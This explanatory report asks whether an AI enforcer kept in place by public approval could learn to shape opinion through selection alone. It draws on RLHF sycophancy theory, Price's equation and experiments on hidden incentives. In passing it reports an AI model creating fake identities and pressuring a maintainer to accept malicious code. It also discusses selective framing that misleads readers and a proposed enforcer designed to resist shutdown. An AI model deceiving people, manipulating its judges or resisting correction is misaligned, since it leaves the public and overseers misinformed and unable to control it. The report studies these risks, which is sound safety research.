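# Whether an AI enforcer selected by public approval would come to shape public opinion without having a goal of its own

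## What is an AI enforcer, and how could approval select it?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that holds power to uphold a narrow set of rules, such as a ban on invasions or on weapons that could kill millions. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from people considering what the world should do once it can build superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. They fear that states racing toward ASI will go to war over it, or that some small group will use it to make a plague, and a single strong enforcer with few duties might prevent both. The enforcer would itself need a check, and an obvious one is public approval, where it keeps its position, or keeps behaving as it does, only while people are satisfied with it. But people's satisfaction depends on what they believe and want as well as on what the enforcer does. Behaviour that raises satisfaction by changing people's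 opinions could therefore be selected just as good work is, even if the system has no aim of persuading anyone.

### The night-watchman proposal

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described such an enforcer in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The name comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman applies the idea to relations between states. The night watchman would stop countries from invading each other and stop large-scale bioterrorism, but would leave ordinary crime to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

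The night watchman would also watch the world closely enough to catch a hidden bioweapon, and it would block or audit any rival ASI. It would prevent premature claims to outer space and "underhanded negotiation tactics" between states, a duty that one commenter on the essay thought hopelessly ambiguous. Its mandate is narrower than a government's but leaves a good deal to interpretation.

Two of its rules matter most for the question of approval. First, the night watchman should resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its creators settle in advance. Second, those procedures should be hard to use. Neyman suggests requiring a consensus of the world's major powers to amend its duties or retire it. The same powers would first negotiate a written statement of its duties, then inspect the training closely enough to trust that the system follows the statement.

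An enforcer of this kind comes close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own existence and to control major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that works almost unseen as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". He notes that when one state goes bad, the damage is usually limited because rivals overtake it, people emigrate, and better-run societies serve as a model for reform. Under a singleton those correctives disappear. An enforcer may pose a further difficulty, since the public would have no second enforcer to compare it with and would depend heavily on the enforcer's own account of its work. Other plans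 avoid the problem by leaving enforcement to governments. In the treaty outlined in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), states impose sanctions on ASI projects and, if all else fails, carry out limited cyber or military strikes.

In Neyman's essay, governments judge the night watchman, and ordinary people's opinions reach the system only through them. The public doesn't rate it during training or vote on whether to keep it, so selection by public approval is an added assumption. It is plausible because a mandate that lapses without public support would partly address two objections that readers raised immediately. One reader asked who watches the night watchman, and another thought a global monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Such a mandate would also be compatible with the self-preservation rule, provided that the creators included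 the vote in the procedures they set in advance.

This report uses one example throughout. Suppose an enforcer discovers a laboratory engineering a lethal virus and disables its equipment. The operation also cuts power to a nearby hospital, and four patients die. The enforcer must then publish a report, and a survey of public approval follows.

### Reward, policy and goals

Much of the argument relies on a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces them with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat observes the temperature and takes an action, turning the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability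 of each action at a given temperature. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings widely. Training makes the choices that preceded reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold. For the enforcer, the observation is everything it knows about the raid, the action is the text of the report, and the reward might be the survey score.

When a task has many steps, training usually aims at the largest expected value of

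$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A high $\gamma$ gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive much later. With $\gamma = 0$ each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, and this is myopic training. A myopically trained enforcer would get credit for the survey that follows this report, and none for the goodwill that the report might bring it next year.

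Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on human approval. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they adjust the first model toward answers the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model's score is at best a proxy for what people want.

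RLHF is also short-sighted in a way that is easy to miss. Lambert notes that it usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, which looks like the opposite of myopia. But one prompt and one answer normally make up a whole episode, so there are no later steps to count. The answer gets its score and the episode ends. (Developers can also train on conversations of several turns, and then the horizon is longer.)

A final goal is something that a system pursues for its own sake and plans toward across many situations. A system trained with reward does not automatically make reward a final goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins, not the button. Turner adds that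 evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Similarly, even if training favours reports that win approval, the enforcer would not necessarily want approval. The argument applies chiefly to one common family of training algorithms, and Turner accepts that some learners do come to value reward.

### Where approval could act

Approval could reach an enforcer through several channels, and they differ in how finely they can shape behaviour.

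Training on ratings is the most fine-grained of these channels. Raters compare draft reports, and each comparison changes the policy slightly. Over many thousands of comparisons, training can select for individual habits of phrasing, including habits that no rater noticed or would defend. Chatbot developers know this channel well. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users.

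Developers may also train several versions of the enforcer and keep the one that does best with a trial audience. Suppose two versions would conduct the laboratory raid in the same way, but one reports the four deaths in the opening paragraph of its report and gets 58 per cent approval, while the other reports them in an annex and gets 66. If the developers go by approval, they install the second version, along with its reporting habits. The use of the annex could have begun as an accident of training, without anyone designing it as a trick.

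Approval could also select an enforcer through renewal, where a legislature votes each year on its budget or the public votes on its mandate. The vote is a single yes or no on everything the system did that year, and by itself it changes nothing inside the enforcer. It works as selection only if a "no" brings in a successor that behaves differently, or if the prospect of a "no" leads the developers to revise the system beforehand.

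Finally, an enforcer could change while in use. Operators might rewrite its instructions after a bad poll, or the enforcer might keep notes on which reports people liked and consult them before writing the next. Such changes don't require retraining and could build up between votes.

These channels can also combine. Developers might train every version myopically and then choose among the versions by the approval each earned over several years. This slower outer loop can favour effects that the training inside it ignores, such as a gradual warming of public opinion. Every channel requires that candidate behaviours differ and that their differences are linked to which behaviours survive. Biologists express this link as a covariance.

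### Five ways approval can rise

A higher approval score gives little information about how the enforcer earned it. The simplest way is to serve people better. For example, before its next raid, the enforcer checks what else the power line supplies and warns the hospital. Nobody dies, and people think better of the enforcer. Anyone who ties an enforcer to approval hopes for this result.

An enforcer panders when it changes its conduct to match public opinion, without changing the opinion itself. This can make it worse at its job. If the public likes a show of strength, the enforcer might demolish the whole laboratory when disabling a few machines would have been enough. A similar behavior in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong.

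Selective reporting is harder to classify. The report on the raid might describe the virus over ten pages and mention the hospital only in an annex, with every sentence true. Whether this is opinion-shaping, in the sense of raising approval by changing what people believe or want, depends on the readers. If everyone already knows about the deaths from the newspapers, leaving them to an annex changes little. If most readers come away believing that nobody died, the report has changed their beliefs, and it counts. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, treat persuasion as communication that misleads or manipulates, and a report can mislead even when everything in it is true.

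The enforcer's messages might also change beliefs or wants more openly. Its reports could repeatedly overstate the threat from secret laboratories, or give reasons to value safety over privacy, until people want the surveillance they used to resent. Some of those reasons might be good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, and rational persuasion, which wins their considered agreement by honest argument. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Opinion-shaping includes both, so an enforcer that shapes opinion has not necessarily done anything wrong.

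Approval can rise without anyone changing their opinion if the enforcer's conduct changes who answers the survey. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines this effect in content recommendation systems, where an algorithm's behaviour can change the mix of users it serves. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 people surveyed approve of the enforcer, and 150 critics from the city around the hospital stop answering surveys after the raid, approval rises from 60 per cent to about 71 per cent (600 of 850). A selection process based only on the percentage will reward the enforcer for this rise, even though its conduct hasn't shaped anyone's opinion.

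Even a full and honest report changes people's beliefs, because they know more after reading it. The sensible comparison therefore holds the raid fixed and measures how much of the approval depends on how the enforcer described it. That requires estimating what people would otherwise have believed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar baseline for recommender systems, which is how people's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. The estimate would probably be harder to make for an enforcer, because it may be the only witness to much of what it does.

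### An incentive without a plan

The more familiar worry about AI persuasion is that a system will seek support to serve its own ends. Levy and colleagues open with an incident from July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It created one false identity to submit the code and another to endorse it, and it sent the project's maintainer emails pressing for approval. Their paper then examines five scenarios in which an AI talks someone at an AI company into weakening control over AI, for example a chief executive who relaxes safety standards. They leave persuasion of the public to social scientists. An enforcer that depends on approval would have the public as its audience, and it might not be pursuing any plan of its own.

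Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Intent also requires the system to reason or plan about how the behaviour serves some objective. To find incentives, they recommend drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's decisions to its reward that runs through whatever the system might have an incentive to influence. For the enforcer, the wording of the report affects what readers believe about the raid, and what they believe affects the score. The enforcer may still not learn to exploit this path if training is too brief or the data too thin. Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to be stronger where a system can influence people easily, as a superintelligent enforcer with the public's attention presumably could.

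They also point to a possible test for intent, which is whether a system would change its behaviour if the effects of its actions changed. Suppose the public came to prefer blunt reports, and the operators told the enforcer so before its next raid. An enforcer that had been listing deaths in the annex to win support would move them to the first page, unless it suspected a trick. One that had merely inherited the habit would keep putting them in the annex until later training or selection removed the habit.

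## How can selection produce opinion-shaping without a goal?

An enforcer might list deaths in an annex simply because earlier versions with that habit survived and others did not. Biologists usually give three conditions for this kind of process. Members of a population must differ in some trait (variation), they must keep the trait from one round to the next or pass it to their copies (inheritance), and members with more of the trait must survive or be copied more often. None of these conditions requires a goal, and the members need not be alive. They could be policies, trial versions of an enforcer or drafts of a report.

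### A worked example

Suppose developers start with 1,000 candidate policies, all equally good at enforcement. One hundred of them shape opinion, say by putting bad news in annexes that few people read. After each year of trials, a panel renews the policies whose approval is high enough and discards the rest. A policy that shapes opinion has a 90 per cent chance of renewal, and any other policy has a 70 per cent chance. On average, 90 of the 100 opinion-shaping policies survive the first review, along with 630 of the other 900. Opinion-shaping policies then make up 90 of the remaining 720, so their share has risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

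The trend is easier to follow in odds. At the start there was one shaper for every nine other policies, and after the review there is one for every seven. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or 9/7, so after $n$ rounds they are

$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{9}{7}\right)^{n}$$

Shapers make up about 45 per cent of the survivors after eight rounds and about 52 per cent after nine. By then only about 75 of the original policies remain, 39 of them shapers. If the developers refilled the empty places with copies of the survivors, the share would follow the same path. No policy changed its behaviour during the nine years or had to discover that annexes help, and the panel may never have noticed the annexes. (A world with one enforcer would not offer a panel 1,000 to choose from, though its developers might still choose among many trial versions.)

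The first step also follows from an equation that George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published around 1970. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

The trait, $z$, is 1 for a policy that shapes opinion and 0 for any other. A bar marks an average over the population, so $\bar z$ is the share of shapers and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in that share over one round. Fitness, $w$, is the expected number of successors a policy leaves. In the example it equals the probability of renewal, because a renewed policy counts as its own successor. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* counts survival towards fitness in the same way. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$, is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive when fitter policies tend to have the trait.

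In the example, the average of $wz$ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, since policies with $z = 0$ add nothing. Average fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the average trait is 0.1. The covariance is therefore 0.09 − 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.018. Dividing by 0.72 gives 0.025, which is the rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance is also the product of two quantities, the variance of the trait and the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to the trait. In the example, the slope is 0.2, the gap between the two renewal probabilities, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If every policy shaped opinion, or none did, the variance would be zero and the share could not change, however much the public liked being soothed. The share would also stay the same if shapers won renewal just as often as the rest, because the slope would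 be zero. Variance is greatest when the population is evenly split, which is why the share rises by about six percentage points in the ninth round but only two and a half in the first.

Inheritance enters through a second term, which the simplest form leaves out:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

$\operatorname{E}$ means an average, and $\Delta z$ is the change in the trait from a policy to its successor. Suppose the developers retrain the survivors each year, and one surviving shaper in five loses the habit. The new term is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018, which cancels the covariance, so the share of shapers stays at 10 per cent. Even a fairly small rate of loss in retraining can therefore stop a well-rewarded habit from spreading.

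Price's equation is an identity: it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that, and that the equation is useful for defining selection, not for predicting what it will do. For the enforcer, the prediction depends on the invented figures 0.9 and 0.7. If journalists regularly exposed the annexes, shapers might win renewal with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and their share would fall to 8.7 per cent in the first round.

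### The same arithmetic in RLHF

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a matching result for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied answers that endorse a user's false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can but aren't sure. A sycophantic answer agrees, and a corrective one explains that it can't.

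Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Before RLHF the model has a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which gives each possible answer some probability. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\operatorname{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. A larger $\beta$ gives reward more weight by reducing the penalty for moving away from the base policy. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. High-reward answers become more common, much as fitter policies did under the panel.

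Now let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour of interest, for instance 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Writing $\pi_\beta$ for the trained policy, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \operatorname{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy. This is Price's equation with $e^{\beta r}$ as fitness. Training raises a behaviour exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the behaviour covaries with the exponentially weighted reward. The proof works for any bounded $g$, so it would apply equally to an enforcer's reports if $g$ were 1 for those that leave most readers believing nobody died.

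When a behaviour is either present or absent, the change becomes

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the base policy does or doesn't show the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights, $e^{\beta r}$, of the two kinds of answer. The figures from the renewal example give 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.72, which is 0.025 again. The product $p_1 p_0$ is the variance. It is close to zero for a model whose answers rarely change to match the user's beliefs, so training has almost nothing to amplify. Similarly, raters could not reward an enforcer for burying bad news if it never did so. But a model trained on human writing has learned from many press releases, which often bury bad news, so its reports would probably vary in this way from the start.

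If $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. Only average rewards matter in this case, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than corrections. With a larger $\beta$, rare answers with very high rewards can determine the result. In an example that follows a construction in the paper, every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred that is brilliant and earns 5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average weights are 1.65 for agreement and 1.11 for correction, so agreement spreads. With $\beta = 2$, they are about 7 and 221, so training favours correction. Strong selection could likewise favour frank reports, provided that the enforcer sometimes produces an excellent one.

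Developers can also leave the model alone, draw $N$ answers from it and use the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-$N$ method the change in the behaviour is exactly

$$N \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. The same formula would cover developers who try out several versions of an enforcer and install the most popular. In the extreme case where every shaping version outscores every other, and a tenth of all versions shape opinion, the best of ten will be a shaper about 65 per cent of the time.

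### Where the bias comes from

In all these formulas, optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it. If frank and evasive reports earned the same rewards, no amount of optimisation would make evasion more common. Shapira and colleagues therefore trace the bias to the people who compare answers.

A reward model usually assumes that a rater's probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. In the common Bradley–Terry version, that difference equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can separate the average scores of the two groups. The paper's measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison. If raters' choices fit the model, agreeing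 answers score higher on average exactly when this measure is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to exceed a bound that grows with the error.

Counting wins can therefore mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09 because the crude flattery almost always loses. Very gentle training would make agreement slightly rarer. Harder training would remove the crude flattery and keep the smooth kind. At $\beta = 1$, agreeing answers have an average weight of 1.35 against 1 for corrections, so agreement spreads. The public's dislike of obvious propaganda might similarly protect it from an enforcer's clumsier reports while the subtle ones become more common.

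Raters may favour agreement because they like answers that seem supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. An enforcer that answers to public approval would be in a similar position, since the people it tries to reassure would also be its judges.

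Using more raters would not necessarily help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Independent errors around a stable preference tend to cancel as the data grow, but a persistent shift remains after averaging and can enter the reward. They present the shift in raters' preferences as a hypothesis to test and have no evidence that it has affected any particular model. Still, the statistical point would hold for a large poll taken during a plague scare.

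### Testing the prediction, and a correction

Shapira and colleagues found that real reward models gave agreeing answers higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The prompts used factual questions from existing tests of sycophancy. Some included a wrong guess from the user, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

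Next they tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-$N$ to a different model that had not yet gone through RLHF. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of the model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the original. The direction of the change matched the theory's prediction. The reward favoured the truth on most prompts.

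The size of the effect, 30 to 40 per cent, is less certain than its direction. The instructions that produced agreement may also have made the answers warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. Those models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Agreeing with what a user already thinks is pandering, so the experiments don't show whether raters reward answers that change their minds. The questions also had known answers, whereas readers often couldn't check an enforcer's report, which might make them more likely to reward a misleading one.

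The paper also derives a correction. It asks for the policy that stays as close as possible to the RLHF result while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. Training reaches that policy if it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. For a given prompt, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

With the figures from the renewal example, the penalty cuts the shapers' weight from 0.9 to 0.7, so their share stays at 10 per cent and the shaping that was there from the start remains. Shapira and colleagues did not test this exact correction, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy. Any such penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that training may produce a model that exploits the detector's mistakes. They expect selective framing to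 be among the things that are hard to detect. That would be a serious weakness for an enforcer, whose reports could mislead by framing alone.

### Firms that survive without foresight

Economics has an older version of this argument. Critics of the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit objected that no manager knows enough to do so. The economist Armen Alchian replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that the theory could do without the assumption, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight when they were only lucky.

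In another of his examples, wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. They may all be telling the truth, but the average firm still comes to use less labour, because firms that happen to use less now have lower costs and survive more often. Similarly, inspectors might examine every version of an enforcer, find that none of them adjusts its reports to win approval, and miss that reviews were steadily removing the franker versions.

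Alchian also noticed that survival depends on doing better than one's actual competitors, not on doing as well as possible. An enforcer would therefore not need to maximise approval, and selection might not push it to. If any rating above 50 per cent secures renewal, and every version gets at least 60, shaping opinion brings no advantage. But selection would reward every extra point of approval if only the most popular version survived.

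Chance can also produce long survival. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, with no skill involved. So ten renewals in a row would not show that an enforcer's way of reporting had helped it win them. One would also need to know how many versions had started and how the others reported.

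People in real economies do plan, and Alchian adds this to his model. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, often without knowing which feature mattered, and some of their copying errors turn out to be improvements. He compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. Developers who modeled a new enforcer on a popular old one might likewise copy its annexes along with everything else. In machine learning, population-based training automates a similar process by replacing worse-scoring learners with copies of better-scoring ones.

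### Explaining a practice by its effects

All of this explains a practice by its effects, and social scientists have learned to distrust such explanations. Marxists, for example, have often explained religion and law by their usefulness to a ruling class. In the 1970s and 1980s, two philosophers sympathetic to Marx, G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster, disagreed about when such an explanation is legitimate.

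They agreed that usefulness alone explains nothing. In *Marxism and functional explanation* (1978), Cohen imagines ten communities without a religion, each about to collapse. A prophet visits them all, but only one community accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. It survives and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it adopted one. Selection does explain why every community still standing is religious. In the same way, nine rounds of review could explain why most surviving policies use annexes, without explaining why any particular policy began using them.

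The two disagreed about whether one must know the mechanism. Cohen thought it could be reasonable to accept such an explanation first and work out the mechanism later. If factories grow in just those industries where growth cuts costs, they probably grow because it cuts costs. Perhaps managers saw the savings and planned for them. Or perhaps they expanded for prestige, knew nothing of the savings, and outlasted their smaller competitors anyway. Cohen calls the second account a "Darwinian elaboration", and it is the kind needed to explain how an enforcer without goals could shape opinion. He also saw that it lets Marxists answer the charge of believing in conspiracies, since useful ideas can spread without anyone designing them to be useful.

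In *Reply to comments* (1983), Elster objected that Cohen wanted to do without any knowledge of the mechanism. In *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory* (1986), he conceded that Cohen's position is hard to fault in principle, but still held that in practice the researcher should find the whole feedback loop, showing how a behaviour's consequences keep similar behaviour going later.

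One of Elster's reasons is that a third factor may produce both the behaviour and the benefit. The subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their position, which suited the rulers, but Elster prefers the explanation that extreme inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness. For an enforcer, a real plague scare could make its reports more alarming and also rally the public behind the enforcer. Alarm and approval would then rise together even if the reports had no effect on approval. Another reason is that a feedback loop may exist without having produced the case at hand. An enforcer might put the hospital deaths in an annex because a secrecy law required it, even if selection would eventually have led to the same result.

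Elster also doubted that social selection works quickly enough. Institutions seldom catch up with changing conditions, because selection has no foresight. This is a serious objection to the case of yearly renewal. In the worked example, shapers needed nine years to become a majority, and public taste in official reports might change several times in that period. A general habit such as playing down failures could raise approval throughout, but a particular message probably would not. Training on ratings is much less vulnerable to this objection, because it can run through many thousands of comparisons before tastes change.

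To meet Elster's demand, the enforcer's loop would need four steps: the wording of reports changes what people believe, those beliefs raise approval, approval decides which policies survive, and the surviving policies keep the wording. In RLHF, engineers build the last two steps, since the reward alters the policy that writes the next answer. Shapira and colleagues confirmed experimentally that behaviour then moves in the direction the reward favours. They didn't test the first two steps, because their raters were not being persuaded of anything.

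If the public votes on whether to renew the enforcer, the last two steps are also in doubt, because a "no" vote may only replace it with a successor that has the same reporting habits.

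## Does rewarding only immediate approval remove the pressure?

Myopic training seems an easy way to stop an enforcer from cultivating public opinion, because it gives no reward for making people more approving later. Suppose that after the laboratory raid the enforcer could publish weekly bulletins about other secret laboratories. The bulletins irritate people at first, and approval in the next survey is 57 per cent, when it would have been 60 without them. A year later people are more frightened, and approval is 68 per cent instead of 60. If the year counts as one step, the bulletins change the total discounted reward by $-3 + 8\gamma$ points, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so training makes them more common whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.375. Myopic training sets $\gamma = 0$, so the change is −3 and the bulletins become rarer.

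Rewarding only immediate approval would be convenient for developers, who wouldn't have to define manipulation or foresee every way the enforcer could slowly shape public opinion. They also wouldn't have to penalise every change in public opinion, a penalty that might stop the enforcer from publishing good evidence. Single-turn RLHF, which *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes as widely adopted, already works this way.

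But some influence works immediately. Putting the hospital deaths in an annex, for example, won eight points of approval at once, so myopic training would favour it. Even the myopic training method in *MONA* (2025) leaves the system with an incentive to make a human rater expect good results from an action. A slower process wrapped around myopic training can also restore the incentive that myopia was meant to remove.

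### Two tests for short-sighted learners

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated this second problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive for some behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the case of the bulletins, later approval does rise, so the incentive is present however the developers train the enforcer, but myopic training is supposed to hide it.

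It is hard to test whether rewarding only immediate approval removes the pressure, because a learner that ignores an incentive may be too weak to exploit it. The researchers therefore built two tests so simple that any learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed to them.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so guessing zero for each gives the smallest expected error. But whenever the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. If that variance is larger than 0.25, the guess lowers the total expected error over the two rounds. A learner trained only on its current error should never make such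 a guess.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more in the current round, whatever it did before, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers want the learner to defect, because a learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own later circumstances, as the enforcer would by publishing bulletins that people dislike at first.

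Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. They almost never gave up reward in the current round for the sake of the next.

### Adding an outer loop

The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it ranks them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the settings that control how each one learns. The learners still trained with $\gamma = 0$ or on current error alone, and the score did not change. Yet in large populations they often failed both tests, cooperating with their future selves in the dilemma and making worse predictions now that made later ones easier.

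The failures were more common with shorter intervals and in larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the dilemma). A larger population is more likely to include, by chance, a learner that cooperates unusually often, which the outer loop then copies. A shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner before short-sighted training pulls it back towards defection.

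Learners cooperated even when the outer loop's interval was a single step, so a longer evaluation period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation: a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round, so it is already collecting the benefit. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. In the next round the original defector earns −½ because of its earlier defection, while the copy, which inherited a cooperator's circumstances, earns ½. A round later both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0. If no other learner changes its behaviour, the outer loop now starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and by the sixth round all five cooperate.

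Judging each version of an enforcer only on its latest survey would still reward long campaigns, because that survey would include the results of whatever the version had done to public opinion in earlier years. Versions that had shaped opinion in their favour would score higher, and the panel would keep them. For an enforcer, this is perhaps more worrying than a long-sighted panel would be, since the panel might believe that its rule gives no reward for long campaigns.

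Two further experiments separated the explanations. When the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer timescale were responsible. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. If the previous action were equally likely to have been either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But learners tend to repeat their previous action. If a learner always did so, cooperating would average 0 and defecting −½, and it would wrongly rate cooperating as the action with the higher immediate reward.

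In three of five runs the Q-learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A larger set of 30 runs produced ten failures. The researchers had given the learner an artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting, and had set its first round as if it had just cooperated. Without that start it always learned to defect. When it did learn to cooperate, it kept cooperating through runs of 50,000 steps. So setting $\gamma$ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even in a learner that isn't selected from a population.

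### A simulated audience

The same paper also simulates something closer to public opinion, a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visits, and the recommender predicts which article the user will click and puts it at the top of the page. Seeing a topic there increases that type of user's interest in it, an effect modeled on the finding that people are more likely to believe claims they have seen before. Users who like what they see also return more often, and the rest visit less often. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict clicks. It can become more accurate by learning what users like, or by ending up with users whose preferences are easier to predict.

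The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

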